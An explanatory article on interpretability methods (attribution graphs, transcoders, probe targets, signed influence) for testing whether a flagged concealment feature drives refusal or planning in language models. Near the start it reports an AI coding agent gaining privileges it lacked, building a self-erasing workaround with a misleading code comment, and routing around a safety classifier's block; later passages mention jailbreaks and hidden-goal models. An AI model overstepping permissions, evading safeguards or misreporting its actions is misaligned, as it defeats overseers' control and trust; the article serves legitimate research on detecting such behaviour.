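# Tracing Whether a Suspect Feature in a Language Model Feeds Refusal or Goal-Directed Planning

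## What a flagged feature is and what an attribution graph shows

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In large language models, they often look for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity. Each feature tends to fire (become active) on one recognisable kind of content, such as the word "digital" or the abstract concept of deception. A flagged feature is one whose label or firing pattern has raised suspicion of a misaligned aim. Researchers can examine it with an attribution graph, which maps how features influence each other and the text the model produces next, for one prompt and one position in the output.

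The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model, describes such a case. An early version of the model, working as a coding agent, needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It found a way to gain the missing privileges and designed the workaround to disable itself after running. A feature representing concealed or deceptive actions fired while the model wrote the line that triggered the workaround. The model's comment in the code gave a more innocent reason for disabling the workaround, which Anthropic acknowledges was technically plausible.

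In another session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model wrote that the block was appropriate, then planned to leave the setting for the user to add later. A cluster of secrecy features fired as it wrote this plan, although the text did not mention concealment. A separate tool produces short verbal summaries of internal activity, which are sometimes false. Its summaries indicated that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around a check, not a judgement by the model that doing so was wrong.

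Suppose a feature labelled "concealment" fires while a model handles a dubious request. The model may be recognising wrongdoing, in which case the feature contributes to a refusal, a warning or a caveat. The feature may instead be driving a plan, making a tool call, a misleading sentence or a cover-up more likely. Or it may fire only because the subject has come up, without affecting the response. Suppressing the feature would remove a safeguard in the first case and weaken the plan in the second.

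One feature can also do more than one of these things. In a session where the model searched for credentials it did not have, Anthropic steered an "unsafe and risky code" feature, which means artificially raising or lowering its activity in the real model. Raising it strongly suppressed the search, often because the model stopped and explicitly refused. Lowering it also suppressed the search, but without refusals, because the model did not consider looking for credentials and went about the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misaligned action more frequent, until refusals took over at higher strengths. Anthropic interprets such features as carrying both the content of the transgression and a negative connotation. If that is right, what such a feature does may depend on the prompt and on how active the feature is.

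### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, word fragments and special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at each token position, as updated by the layers, is called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers added.

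A layer typically has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, so a word near the end of a prompt can depend on one near the start. The attention pattern determines how much information each position takes from each earlier one. The MLP works within a single position, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next. The model produces both a refusal and a command to delete a file as tokens, so the same method can in principle trace either one back through the model.

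### Features and their labels

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to study a model neuron by neuron. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot devote each neuron to a single concept. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse dictionary, to reproduce the model's activity from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which can be active at once. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), that list is often at least 32 times as long as the list of numbers it is used to reproduce.

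A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activity it receives, so its features show what the model represents at one place. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and reproduces its output, so its features can stand in for that step of the computation. The flagged features in the Mythos Preview sessions came from a sparse autoencoder about two thirds of the way up the model. To follow one of them through a transcoder-based graph, a researcher would first have to find transcoder features that fire at the same point, and a close match may not exist.

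To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large collection of text and gather the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. They usually also list the tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses in the output. A person or another language model then writes a short description based on this material. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They found features easiest to label in early layers, when they respond to particular words, and in late layers, when they promote particular words. A feature for concealment would normally be in the middle layers, where features are more abstract and take more work to label.

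Anthropic's flagging process for Mythos Preview started with a list of worrying concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (gaming the score on a task). An automated pipeline found matching features by comparing the model's activity on paired texts with and without each concept. Anthropic then sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature's peak activity reached the top one per cent of a reference set. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters and discarded the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. Staff reviewed the most concerning clusters by hand. This filtering removes the most obvious false alarms, but it does not establish that the feature caused anything in the remaining transcripts.

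A label built from activating text describes when a feature fires, not what the feature does once it has fired. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured this gap in four models. They amplified a feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", did the same with two random features, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text matched the label. Labels made from activating text did worse on this test than labels made from the tokens a feature promotes, but better at predicting which inputs make the feature fire. The margins were often large, up to 15 to 30 per cent. Descriptions that combined both types of evidence did best overall.

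In one of their examples, a feature fired mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and it promoted the idea of war in the output. Together, these suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who labeled it from the promoted tokens alone might have flagged it as violent, and someone who labeled it from the activating text alone would have passed it over. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates input features, which track what is in the text, from output features, which shape what the model writes next. One input feature fired strongly on the word "primary" but gave no useful control over the output. Steering with it at high strength only made the model repeat the word "school".

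A label that also lists a feature's promoted tokens can still miss what the feature does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Both had activating examples about green, and their top promoted tokens were all related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other left the answer unchanged. A feature in the middle of a model acts largely through the later features it feeds, which neither its activating text nor its promoted tokens show. An attribution graph is used to identify those later features for a particular prompt.

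### From the model to the graph

Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. (A simpler per-layer transcoder reproduces each MLP separately.) Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder's features gives a replacement model whose parts are easier to interpret, but which only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts, and small errors can compound from layer to layer.

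For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns, and hold those patterns fixed, along with some scaling factors inside the network. At every layer and position, they also add back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version of it. With these corrections, the replacement model produces exactly the same outputs as the original. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it does not prove that the original reaches those outputs by the same steps.

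A second reason to freeze the attention patterns is that the input to any feature then becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, so the researchers can attribute each share to its source. Because the patterns are frozen, however, the graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved.

An attribution graph of this type has four kinds of node:

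- token embeddings, which represent the words of the prompt;
- features, each at the particular token position where it is active;
- error nodes, which hold the part of the computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce, and which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones;
- output logits, the scores of the candidate next tokens.

An edge is the direct, signed contribution of one node to another on this prompt, where "direct" means that it doesn't pass through any other feature. Its size depends on how active the source is and how strongly the source's output affects what the receiving node responds to. A positive edge pushes the receiving node up, and a negative edge pushes it down. Influence that passes through other features appears as a chain of edges, or route. Most of what matters about a flagged feature is probably in these routes.

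A full graph is too large to inspect because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, usually leaving hundreds, and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. They then group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried covered every case.

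In a simple example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" feed features that promote naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas. Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the real model and test it there. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features that promote naming a capital largely unaffected. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

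A flagged feature is in the same position as "Texas" in this graph. Its label may be accurate, but we still need to determine whether its outgoing edges lead to features that promote a refusal, features that prepare an action, or nothing that strongly affects the output.

### Where the method comes from and which models it covers

This form of the method comes from two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues set out the technique, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. In May, Anthropic released an open-source version, circuit-tracer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the library to Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in its fellowship programme. The library computes and displays a graph for a given prompt, and lets the user annotate the graph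 and set features to new values to see how the output changes. Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse features and generate graphs without writing code.

Other groups soon re-implemented the method. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reported that these replications had reproduced many of the original findings, mostly in small models. They also reported that users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. They describe a graph as an "execution trace" because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Similarly, a graph shows a flagged feature's role only on the prompt that was traced.

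Tracing a feature requires a trained dictionary for the model. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, gives the following for version 0.5.0 of the library.

| Model | Size (parameters) | Transcoders available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | per-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | per-layer |
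| GPT-OSS | 20 billion | cross-layer |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | per-layer |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) also provides sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Gemma 3, and its demonstration page concentrates on safety-relevant features in the 27-billion-parameter chat model. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that users can search more than 64 million Gemma 3 features on Neuronpedia. They also extended circuit-tracer to any model in the Transformers library, if the user supplies a short mapping of the model's parts. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia can now include attention nodes in its graphs for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

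All the models in the table have openly available weights. Because Claude Mythos Preview's weights are not public, outside researchers cannot run these tools on the sessions in which its concealment features fired.

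## Choosing prompts and targets that can separate the explanations

To build an attribution graph, a researcher first picks a target, the output token or internal direction whose causes they want to trace. The graph contains little besides what contributed to that target, so whether a flagged feature seems to support a refusal or an action depends partly on the target chosen. It also depends on the prompt, since on some prompts all three explanations predict much the same graph.

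### What each explanation predicts

Suppose again that a "concealment" feature fires on a dubious request. The table shows how the feature should influence different targets under each explanation. These predictions follow from what the explanations mean, not from measurements, and apply to whole routes as well as single edges.

| Target | Feature helps the model recognise wrongdoing | Feature helps drive a plan | Feature fires only because the subject came up |
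|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal opening, such as "I" | positive | negative or near zero | near zero |
| Caveat word, such as "However" | positive, unless the model refuses outright | negative or near zero | near zero |
| Features for a planned action | negative or near zero | positive | near zero |
| Tool name or argument that carries out the action | negative | positive | near zero |
| Token that begins to state the awkward fact | positive | negative | near zero |
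| Token that replaces or skips the fact | negative | positive | near zero |

A single target token is rarely enough to separate the explanations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku broke off a forbidden answer with "However", Lindsey and colleagues found a cluster of refusal features that made "However" less likely and promoted a blunter refusal beginning with "I". A negative edge from a feature to a caveat word is therefore compatible with that feature detecting wrongdoing, so the researcher also has to check the feature's effect on the refusal opening.

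A feature can also have positive routes into both refusal and action, as the "unsafe and risky code" feature in Claude Mythos Preview may have.

### Choosing the target token

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned in training to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues use the first "I" as a proxy for the initial decision to refuse. Other models begin refusals differently, and "I" can also open a helpful reply. Before relying on the proxy, a researcher should let the model finish several answers and check whether the opening "I" leads to a refusal.

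*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives some idea of how well a fixed opening works as a stand-in for refusal. The study labelled full answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 11,000 prompts as refusals or not, and used the probability of "I can't" as the stand-in. That opening accounted for about 88 per cent of the refusals, but its probability was less good at ranking prompts. In a random pair of one refused and one answered prompt, the refused one scored higher about 76 per cent of the time. The labels also counted answers that redirected the user or declined only part of a request as refusals, and these need not start with a stock phrase.

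A caveat usually comes later in the answer. Because a graph covers one output position, the researcher has to trace the caveat from the position where "However" appears. A graph from the first word of the answer may contain nothing about the caveat.

Some models provide a convenient target for actions. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-8B, which starts its response with a special marker whenever it decides to call a tool. The decision can therefore be measured by whether that marker is the most likely first token. But the marker only shows that the model is calling some tool, and an agent may begin with it whether it edits a permitted file or a forbidden one. To separate these cases, the target has to be the tool name, file path or setting where the two calls first differ.

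A test for planning needs a target near the end of the plan. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they traced back from the rhyme word "rabbit" and found that features for it were already active before the line began. For a model with a hidden goal, they traced back from the word "And" at the start of an addition nobody had asked for. In both cases, the suspected plan should explain the target word better than the rest of the prompt does.

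Omission is the hardest case because the missing fact has no token in the output. The researcher can look for the point where the actual answer differs from an honest one and compare the two candidate tokens there. For a misleading code comment, this could be the first word that differs from an honest comment.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested how often such a point exists in ordinary model failures. They defined the target as the earliest token at which the model leaves a correct course. They had four language models propose this token, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. Substituting an alternative token had to put the model back on course, and the original token had to score more than 1 higher than the alternative, making the original at least 2.7 times as likely. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma despite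 being told not to use any, and the alternative was "and".

Clean pairs appeared in 41 per cent of failures on a mathematics benchmark, but only about 20 per cent on coding and instruction-following and 17 per cent on agent tasks. The models were small, and some may have been unable to recover even from a good alternative, so stronger models might do better. Still, many failures probably build up over several steps and have no single decisive token.

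### What a graph from one token leaves out

Suppose a flagged feature weakly supports a refusal and strongly supports a tool call, and the model refuses. A graph traced back from "I", the first token of the refusal, keeps the nodes that contribute to that token. Pruning can remove the features that connect the flagged feature to the tool call, because they contribute nothing to the refusal. The flagged feature then looks harmless, because the graph shows only its support for the refusal.

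The default settings do not reliably prevent this. According to Hanna and colleagues, circuit-tracer starts from the most likely next tokens and stops adding them at ten tokens or 95 per cent of the total probability, whichever comes first. A tool call with a 3 per cent chance may be left out. Even if it is included, the pruning method described by Ameisen and colleagues weights each output token by its probability, so paths that lead only to an unlikely token are more likely to be removed.

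Yet unlikely tokens can be informative. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals) that led Haiku to start giving forbidden instructions. A few words in, Haiku still had about a 5 per cent chance of writing "I" and going on to refuse. Tracing "I" at that position would show what was still pushing towards refusal while the model complied.

The remedy is to trace the alternative token as well, or to trace the difference between the two scores, which circuit-tracer also allows. An edge into the difference is the edge into one token minus the edge into the other. If a feature adds 2.0 to the score of a tool name and 1.8 to the score of "I", it appears to support the action strongly in a graph traced from the tool name alone, but it raises the tool name's score relative to "I" by only 0.2. Differences matter because adding the same amount to every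 token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Looking at the two graphs separately is still useful. A feature that favours the tool name over "I" by 1.0 may be promoting the action or suppressing the refusal, and the difference alone doesn't show which. A feature that promotes the action belongs to the plan, but one that suppresses the refusal may only be weakening a safeguard and have nothing to do with planning.

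By default, graphs contain only active features, so tracing a second token does not add features that never fired. In the jailbreak, Lindsey and colleagues could see from the graph how Haiku produced the first words of its answer, but not why the refusal features had stayed mostly inactive. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing two prompts and examining the features that are active on at least one of them.

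### Matched prompts

Paired prompts should differ as little as possible beyond the thing under study. For example, Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed, but will write one for either product alone. These requests share a format and most of their words. If a flagged feature helps detect the danger, it should have a stronger path to "I" when both products appear.

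Comparing harmful prompts with harmless versions does not rule out a feature that merely tracks a dangerous subject, because the subject changes along with the harm. To test for such a feature, the researcher needs to compare a request to do something with a request to discuss it. For example, one prompt might ask an agent to hide a change to a file, and the other to explain how people hide such changes. If the feature is equally active on both prompts and has little or no effect on what the model does in either case, it becomes more likely that the feature only tracks the subject.

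Gong and colleagues built 500 similar pairs from ordinary coding tasks. The prompts in each pair differed in a single verb, such as "write" or "discuss", and they kept only pairs in which the verb decided whether the model called a tool. The instructions and tool descriptions around the request made calling a tool the default. The average call probability was 0.85 with neutral wording and 0.004 with wording that asked for analysis. In the layers where the difference between paired prompts mainly arose, features more active on the "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to that difference as features more active on the "write" prompts.

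A graph of the "write" prompt alone would largely miss those suppressing features. Likewise, a model may make a suspect tool call because nothing suppressed it, while the flagged feature contributes little. Since Gong and colleagues screened their pairs for a clear flip, the result may not hold for more ambiguous requests.

Prompts can also keep the harm constant and change the setting. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests as conversation and as tasks with tools. Every model refused less often with tools, by 16 to 84 percentage points, though the two settings used different scoring methods, which may affect the size of the gap. Harmful and harmless requests still produced distinguishable internal activity in both settings, but refusal required a stronger internal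 signal of harm with tools.

This complicates the table because a feature may help the model recognise harm without the model turning that recognition into a refusal. The feature would then have little influence on the refusal opening, "I". A missing route into "I" is therefore not enough to show that the feature drives a plan. There should also be a positive route from the feature into the action.

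### Paired completions of one prompt

Changing the prompt usually changes how active the flagged feature is, which makes its edges harder to compare. Sampling several completions of one prompt avoids this problem. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, an OpenAI study, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) use prompts that a model sometimes responds to well and sometimes badly, and look for the features that favour the bad responses.

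To measure a feature's contribution exactly, they would replace its activity with its average value and see how much less likely the completion became. That would take a separate run for every feature, and their dictionaries typically hold two million. They therefore estimate the effect from the gradient, which measures how a small change in activity would change the loss. (The loss is lower when the completion is more likely.) For feature i at prompt token t, the estimate is:

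δᵢₜ = −(gₜ · dᵢ) × ((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, aₜ is the model's activity at a middle layer, ā is the average activity over many prompts, and gₜ is the gradient. If the gradient along the feature is −2 and the feature is 3 units above its average, the score is 6, so the feature made the completion more likely. To calculate what they call Δ-attribution, the researchers average the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtract the good completion's result from the bad one's, and average the differences over many pairs.

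Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activity term is identical for each and only the gradients differ. Even a feature that fires strongly gets a high score only if it favours one completion over the other.

Their first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. From 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions, they selected the 100 features with the highest Δ-attribution. Many were associated with words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker". The second case study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have.

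For comparison, Dupre la Tour and Mossing also selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between each misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then steered with both these features and the ones chosen by Δ-attribution, lowering them in the misaligned model and raising them in the aligned one. In both case studies, the Δ-attribution list contained more features that could change the behaviour in either direction, and their average effect was larger. They did not find this surprising, because Δ-attribution selects features for their influence on the bad completions and the activity comparison does not. The result is still good evidence against judging a flagged feature by how much more it fires in a misbehaving model.

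The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies. Steering with it also increased each behaviour the most, raising misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. Long-form political argument activated it most strongly, and its associated words included "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". The researchers named it the "provocative" feature because steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary writing. A search for labels about deception or harm could easily have missed it.

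A researcher could apply the method to a flagged feature by pairing completions that refuse with completions that act. Because the score covers a whole completion, it can also handle omissions that no single token captures. But it does not show the route from the feature to the completion, and it covers only features active before the two completions diverge. The Mythos Preview concealment feature fired while the model was writing code, so the shared text would have to extend to that point.

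The estimate is also reliable only while the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's actual and average activity. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using completions the model itself produced, since the aim is to find what caused its behaviour. Using text written by someone else could instead identify features that could produce such text.

### Tracing back from a probe direction

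A model can represent a concept without expressing it in the next token. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message in neutral terms. The model might continue the report with "removed". A graph traced from "removed" explains why the model predicted that word, but not how it recognised the toxicity. They call this limit the token bottleneck.

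Palit and colleagues' alternative, concept-targeted attribution, starts from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in the model's internal activity. The probe gives the concept a direction θ, and its score on a residual stream x is the dot product θ · x. They build the graph as usual but target this score instead of a token's score, so the graph shows which features made the concept detectable on that prompt. They place the target at the layer where the average probe score rises most sharply.

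One study compared graphs from probes and from output tokens in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For toxicity in Gemma, removing the features found only in the probe graph cut the average probe score from 103 to 41 and never changed the next token. Removing the features found only in the token graph changed the next token every time and left the average score at 102. Part of this separation follows from the set-up, because features in layers above the probe can affect the output but not the probe's score.

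The separation was weaker for truthfulness. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the score from 42 to 30 and changed the next token on a quarter of the prompts. Removing the features in both graphs lowered the score to 3. In Llama, removing the probe-only features had almost no effect on the score. Concealment may be closer to truthfulness than to toxicity here, since it also depends on what the model treats as true.

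A probe may also detect something simpler than its name suggests. In one case, most of the signal for toxicity came from two first-layer features that fire on insults and slurs. A "harmful request" probe could similarly respond to alarming words, and a flagged feature that feeds it might only detect those words.

Palit and colleagues did not test probes for refusal or planning, but Rodríguez and colleagues derive two directions that could serve as targets. One separates harmful from harmless requests, and the other separates harmful requests that were refused from those that were answered. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the package page for circuit-tracer, lists a demonstration of using custom directions as targets. If a flagged feature strongly influences the harm direction but not the refusal direction, it probably helps the model recognise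 harm without helping it refuse. The researcher still has to trace back from the tool name or argument to find out whether the feature also supports the action.

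## Measuring how much of the feature's influence reaches each target

After choosing a prompt and targets, the researcher can measure how much the flagged feature contributes to each target and whether it raises or lowers that target. The graph's edges give only direct contributions, so the researcher also has to add up the contributions that pass through later features. The standard way of doing this ignores plus and minus signs, so it can't show whether a feature promotes an action or holds it back.

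### Calculating an edge

Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source feature s to a target t as:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much the target's input changes for each unit of source activity. If a "concealment" feature fires at 4 and its weight to a refusal feature is 0.5, the edge is +2. If it fired at 8 with the same weight, the edge would be +4. The weight can also differ between prompts, because it depends partly on where the attention patterns send information. Comparing connections across many prompts therefore requires a different measure.

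An active source feature adds its own vector to the residual stream, and the target feature responds to one direction in the stream. The weight measures how much of the source's vector reaches the target's layer and token position and lines up with that direction. The vector can stay at its own position, or attention heads can carry a transformed copy to later positions, and the weight sums all these paths. With a cross-layer transcoder, it also sums what the source writes at every layer before the target.

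To calculate this, Ameisen and colleagues use a backward pass, the procedure that training uses to work out how a result depends on everything before it. They start from the target's direction and run the pass back through the model, blocking it at every nonlinear step: the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the scaling factors used in normalisation. Blocking it at the MLP outputs keeps each edge direct.

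The remaining computation is linear, so the edges are exact for the local replacement model. One backward pass computes every edge into one target, and repeating it for each node completes the graph. Hanna and colleagues contrast this with two earlier methods. Setting each active feature to zero in turn took a separate run of the model per feature, while gradient estimates were faster but less accurate.

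The computation required still grows with the number of active features, and long prompts have many. The packaged version of circuit-tracer from Hanna and colleagues includes at most 7,500 features by default. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of how models prepare for words they have yet to write, uses the same limit. On a long agent transcript, this limit could exclude a flagged feature that has little influence on the chosen targets.

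### Adding up the routes

The edges into an active feature add up to its activity. If a feature fires at 5 and one of its incoming edges is +2, the source of that edge supplied 40 per cent of its activity. Chaining these shares gives a node's influence on any node further along.

Ameisen and colleagues do this with unsigned shares. They replace every edge with its absolute value, then divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that the shares add up to 1. They call the resulting table A, reusing the letter, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence through routes of two edges, A³ gives routes of three edges, and so on. The sum over all lengths is the influence matrix:

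B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula on the right gives the whole sum in one step.

Each entry of B is a node's influence score on a target, which is the probability that a random walk backwards through the graph from the target passes through that node. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to that input's share. The score is therefore always between 0 and 1.

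In tests on the original model, this score predicted the effects of ablation better than direct edges alone did. But those tests measured only the size of the effect, not its direction.

### A worked example

Suppose a "concealment" feature, S, has an activation of 4 while an agent handles a dubious request. S feeds a "harmful request" feature, H, and a feature for the planned action, P. The two targets are R, the first token of a refusal, and T, the token that would begin the tool call. The numbers in this example are invented.

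| Source | Edge to H | Edge to P | Edge to R | Edge to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (fires at 4) | +2 | +1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| H (fires at 5) | none | none | +3 | −1 |
| P (fires at 4) | none | none | none | +2 |
| Other inputs | +3 | +3 | none | none |
| Errors | none | none | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **4.0** | **1.6** |

S supplies 2 of H's 5 units, so we credit it with 40 per cent of H's effects, or +1.2 on R and −0.4 on T. It also supplies a quarter of P's activity, so we credit it with a quarter of P's edge to T, or +0.5.

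For the unsigned scores, the absolute edge weights into R add up to 4.0 (0.4 + 3 + 0.6), as do those into T (0.2 + 1 + 2 + 0.8). H's share of R is 3 / 4.0 = 0.75, and S's share of H is 0.4, so the route from S through H to R scores 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. The same calculation gives the scores for the other routes.

| Route | Signed contribution | Unsigned influence |
|---|---|---|
| S → R | +0.4 | 0.10 |
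| S → H → R | +1.2 | 0.30 |
| **All routes to R** | **+1.6** | **0.40** |
| S → T | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| S → H → T | −0.4 | 0.10 |
| S → P → T | +0.5 | 0.125 |
| **All routes to T** | **−0.1** | **0.275** |

The unsigned scores suggest that S matters a good deal to both the refusal and the tool call, but they don't show that S promotes the refusal and, on balance, slightly suppresses the tool call. If both negative edges into T were positive, S's signed total on T would be +1.1 and S would clearly support the tool call, but its unsigned score would still be 0.275.

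The signed total can also mislead, because routes with opposite signs cancel. S pushes the tool call down by 0.6 through two routes and up by 0.5 through the plan, so its total on T is −0.1, close to what one would expect of a feature that fires only because the subject came up. If a jailbreak or an unfamiliar setting stopped H from suppressing the tool call, S's total on T would rise to +0.3. A researcher should therefore report the positive and negative routes separately and name the features they pass through.

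A signed total also relies on influence shrinking smoothly as S does. Without S, H and P would both fall to 3, which would lower R from 4.0 to 2.4 and raise T from 1.6 to 1.7, in line with the totals. But a transcoder feature switches off completely when its input falls below a threshold. If P's threshold were 3.5, removing S would switch P off and T would fall to 0.2 instead of rising, so by this test S strongly supports the tool call.

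Cancellation of this kind occurs in trained networks. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, looked for it in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. One neuron was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". They split its effect into the 16,384 paths leading from it to that score. The positive and negative paths almost cancelled out, though they were about as strong as in cases where the neuron had a large net effect. They also studied an image classifier and a model of the mouse retina, but no language models, so we don't know how often this happens in them.

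A real graph has far too many routes to list by hand. Liu and colleagues point out that finding the strongest paths for a single input with fixed connections is a standard problem with efficient algorithms. An attribution graph appears to qualify, since it covers one prompt and has fixed edges. The researcher could therefore rank the signed routes from S to T instead of relying on one total.

Ameisen and colleagues also mention setting negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, a 2026 study of image models, does this when passing credit back from the output. In the example, S's score on T would become about 0.18, all of it through P. This would make the route through the plan easy to see but remove the suppression. It would also remove any route in which S suppresses a feature that suppresses the tool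 call, even though such a route makes the call more likely.

Signed shares can become very large when a feature's inputs nearly cancel. If a feature receives +10 from one source and −9 from another, its activity is 1, and the first source's signed share is 10. Small errors in such a feature can then distort every route through it. Unsigned shares are more stable, so they are a reasonable basis for deciding which nodes to keep.

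### Pruning the graph

Pruning is the main use of the influence scores. Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output tokens, weighted by how likely each token is. They keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the receiving node's input by that node's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98 per cent of the total edge score. This typically leaves about one edge in 500.

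They call these thresholds arbitrary and chose them to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. They report how the node threshold changes the result for one acronym-completion prompt. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph explains, with pruned nodes counted as unexplained.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
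|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The same threshold can leave graphs of very different sizes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, and its denser graphs still had about 585 features at a threshold of 0.7.

Pruning can easily remove a route to an unlikely token, as the worked example shows. R scores 4.0 and T scores 1.6, so if these were the only two candidates, the model would refuse about 92 per cent of the time. Weighting by those probabilities gives H an influence score of 0.71 and S 0.39, but P just 0.04, because P acts only on the unlikely tool call. P therefore has about 2 per cent of the total influence, and pruning to the top 80 per cent removes it. Any surviving routes from S to T would suppress T.

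When the researcher traces from T alone, P's score rises to 0.5, the highest in the graph. If a route is missing, the researcher can also raise the node threshold to see whether it appears. The signed edges are available before pruning, so the researcher can calculate the flagged feature's contributions from the full graph and use the pruned graph only for reading.

### Grouping features into supernodes

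Even a pruned graph usually contains several features that have nearly the same function. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three features for the word "digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, and all three features had positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers merged them into one supernode.

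Features can also be narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Concealment might similarly be spread over many features, each covering some kinds of it, so the flagged feature may carry only part of the model's response to concealment.

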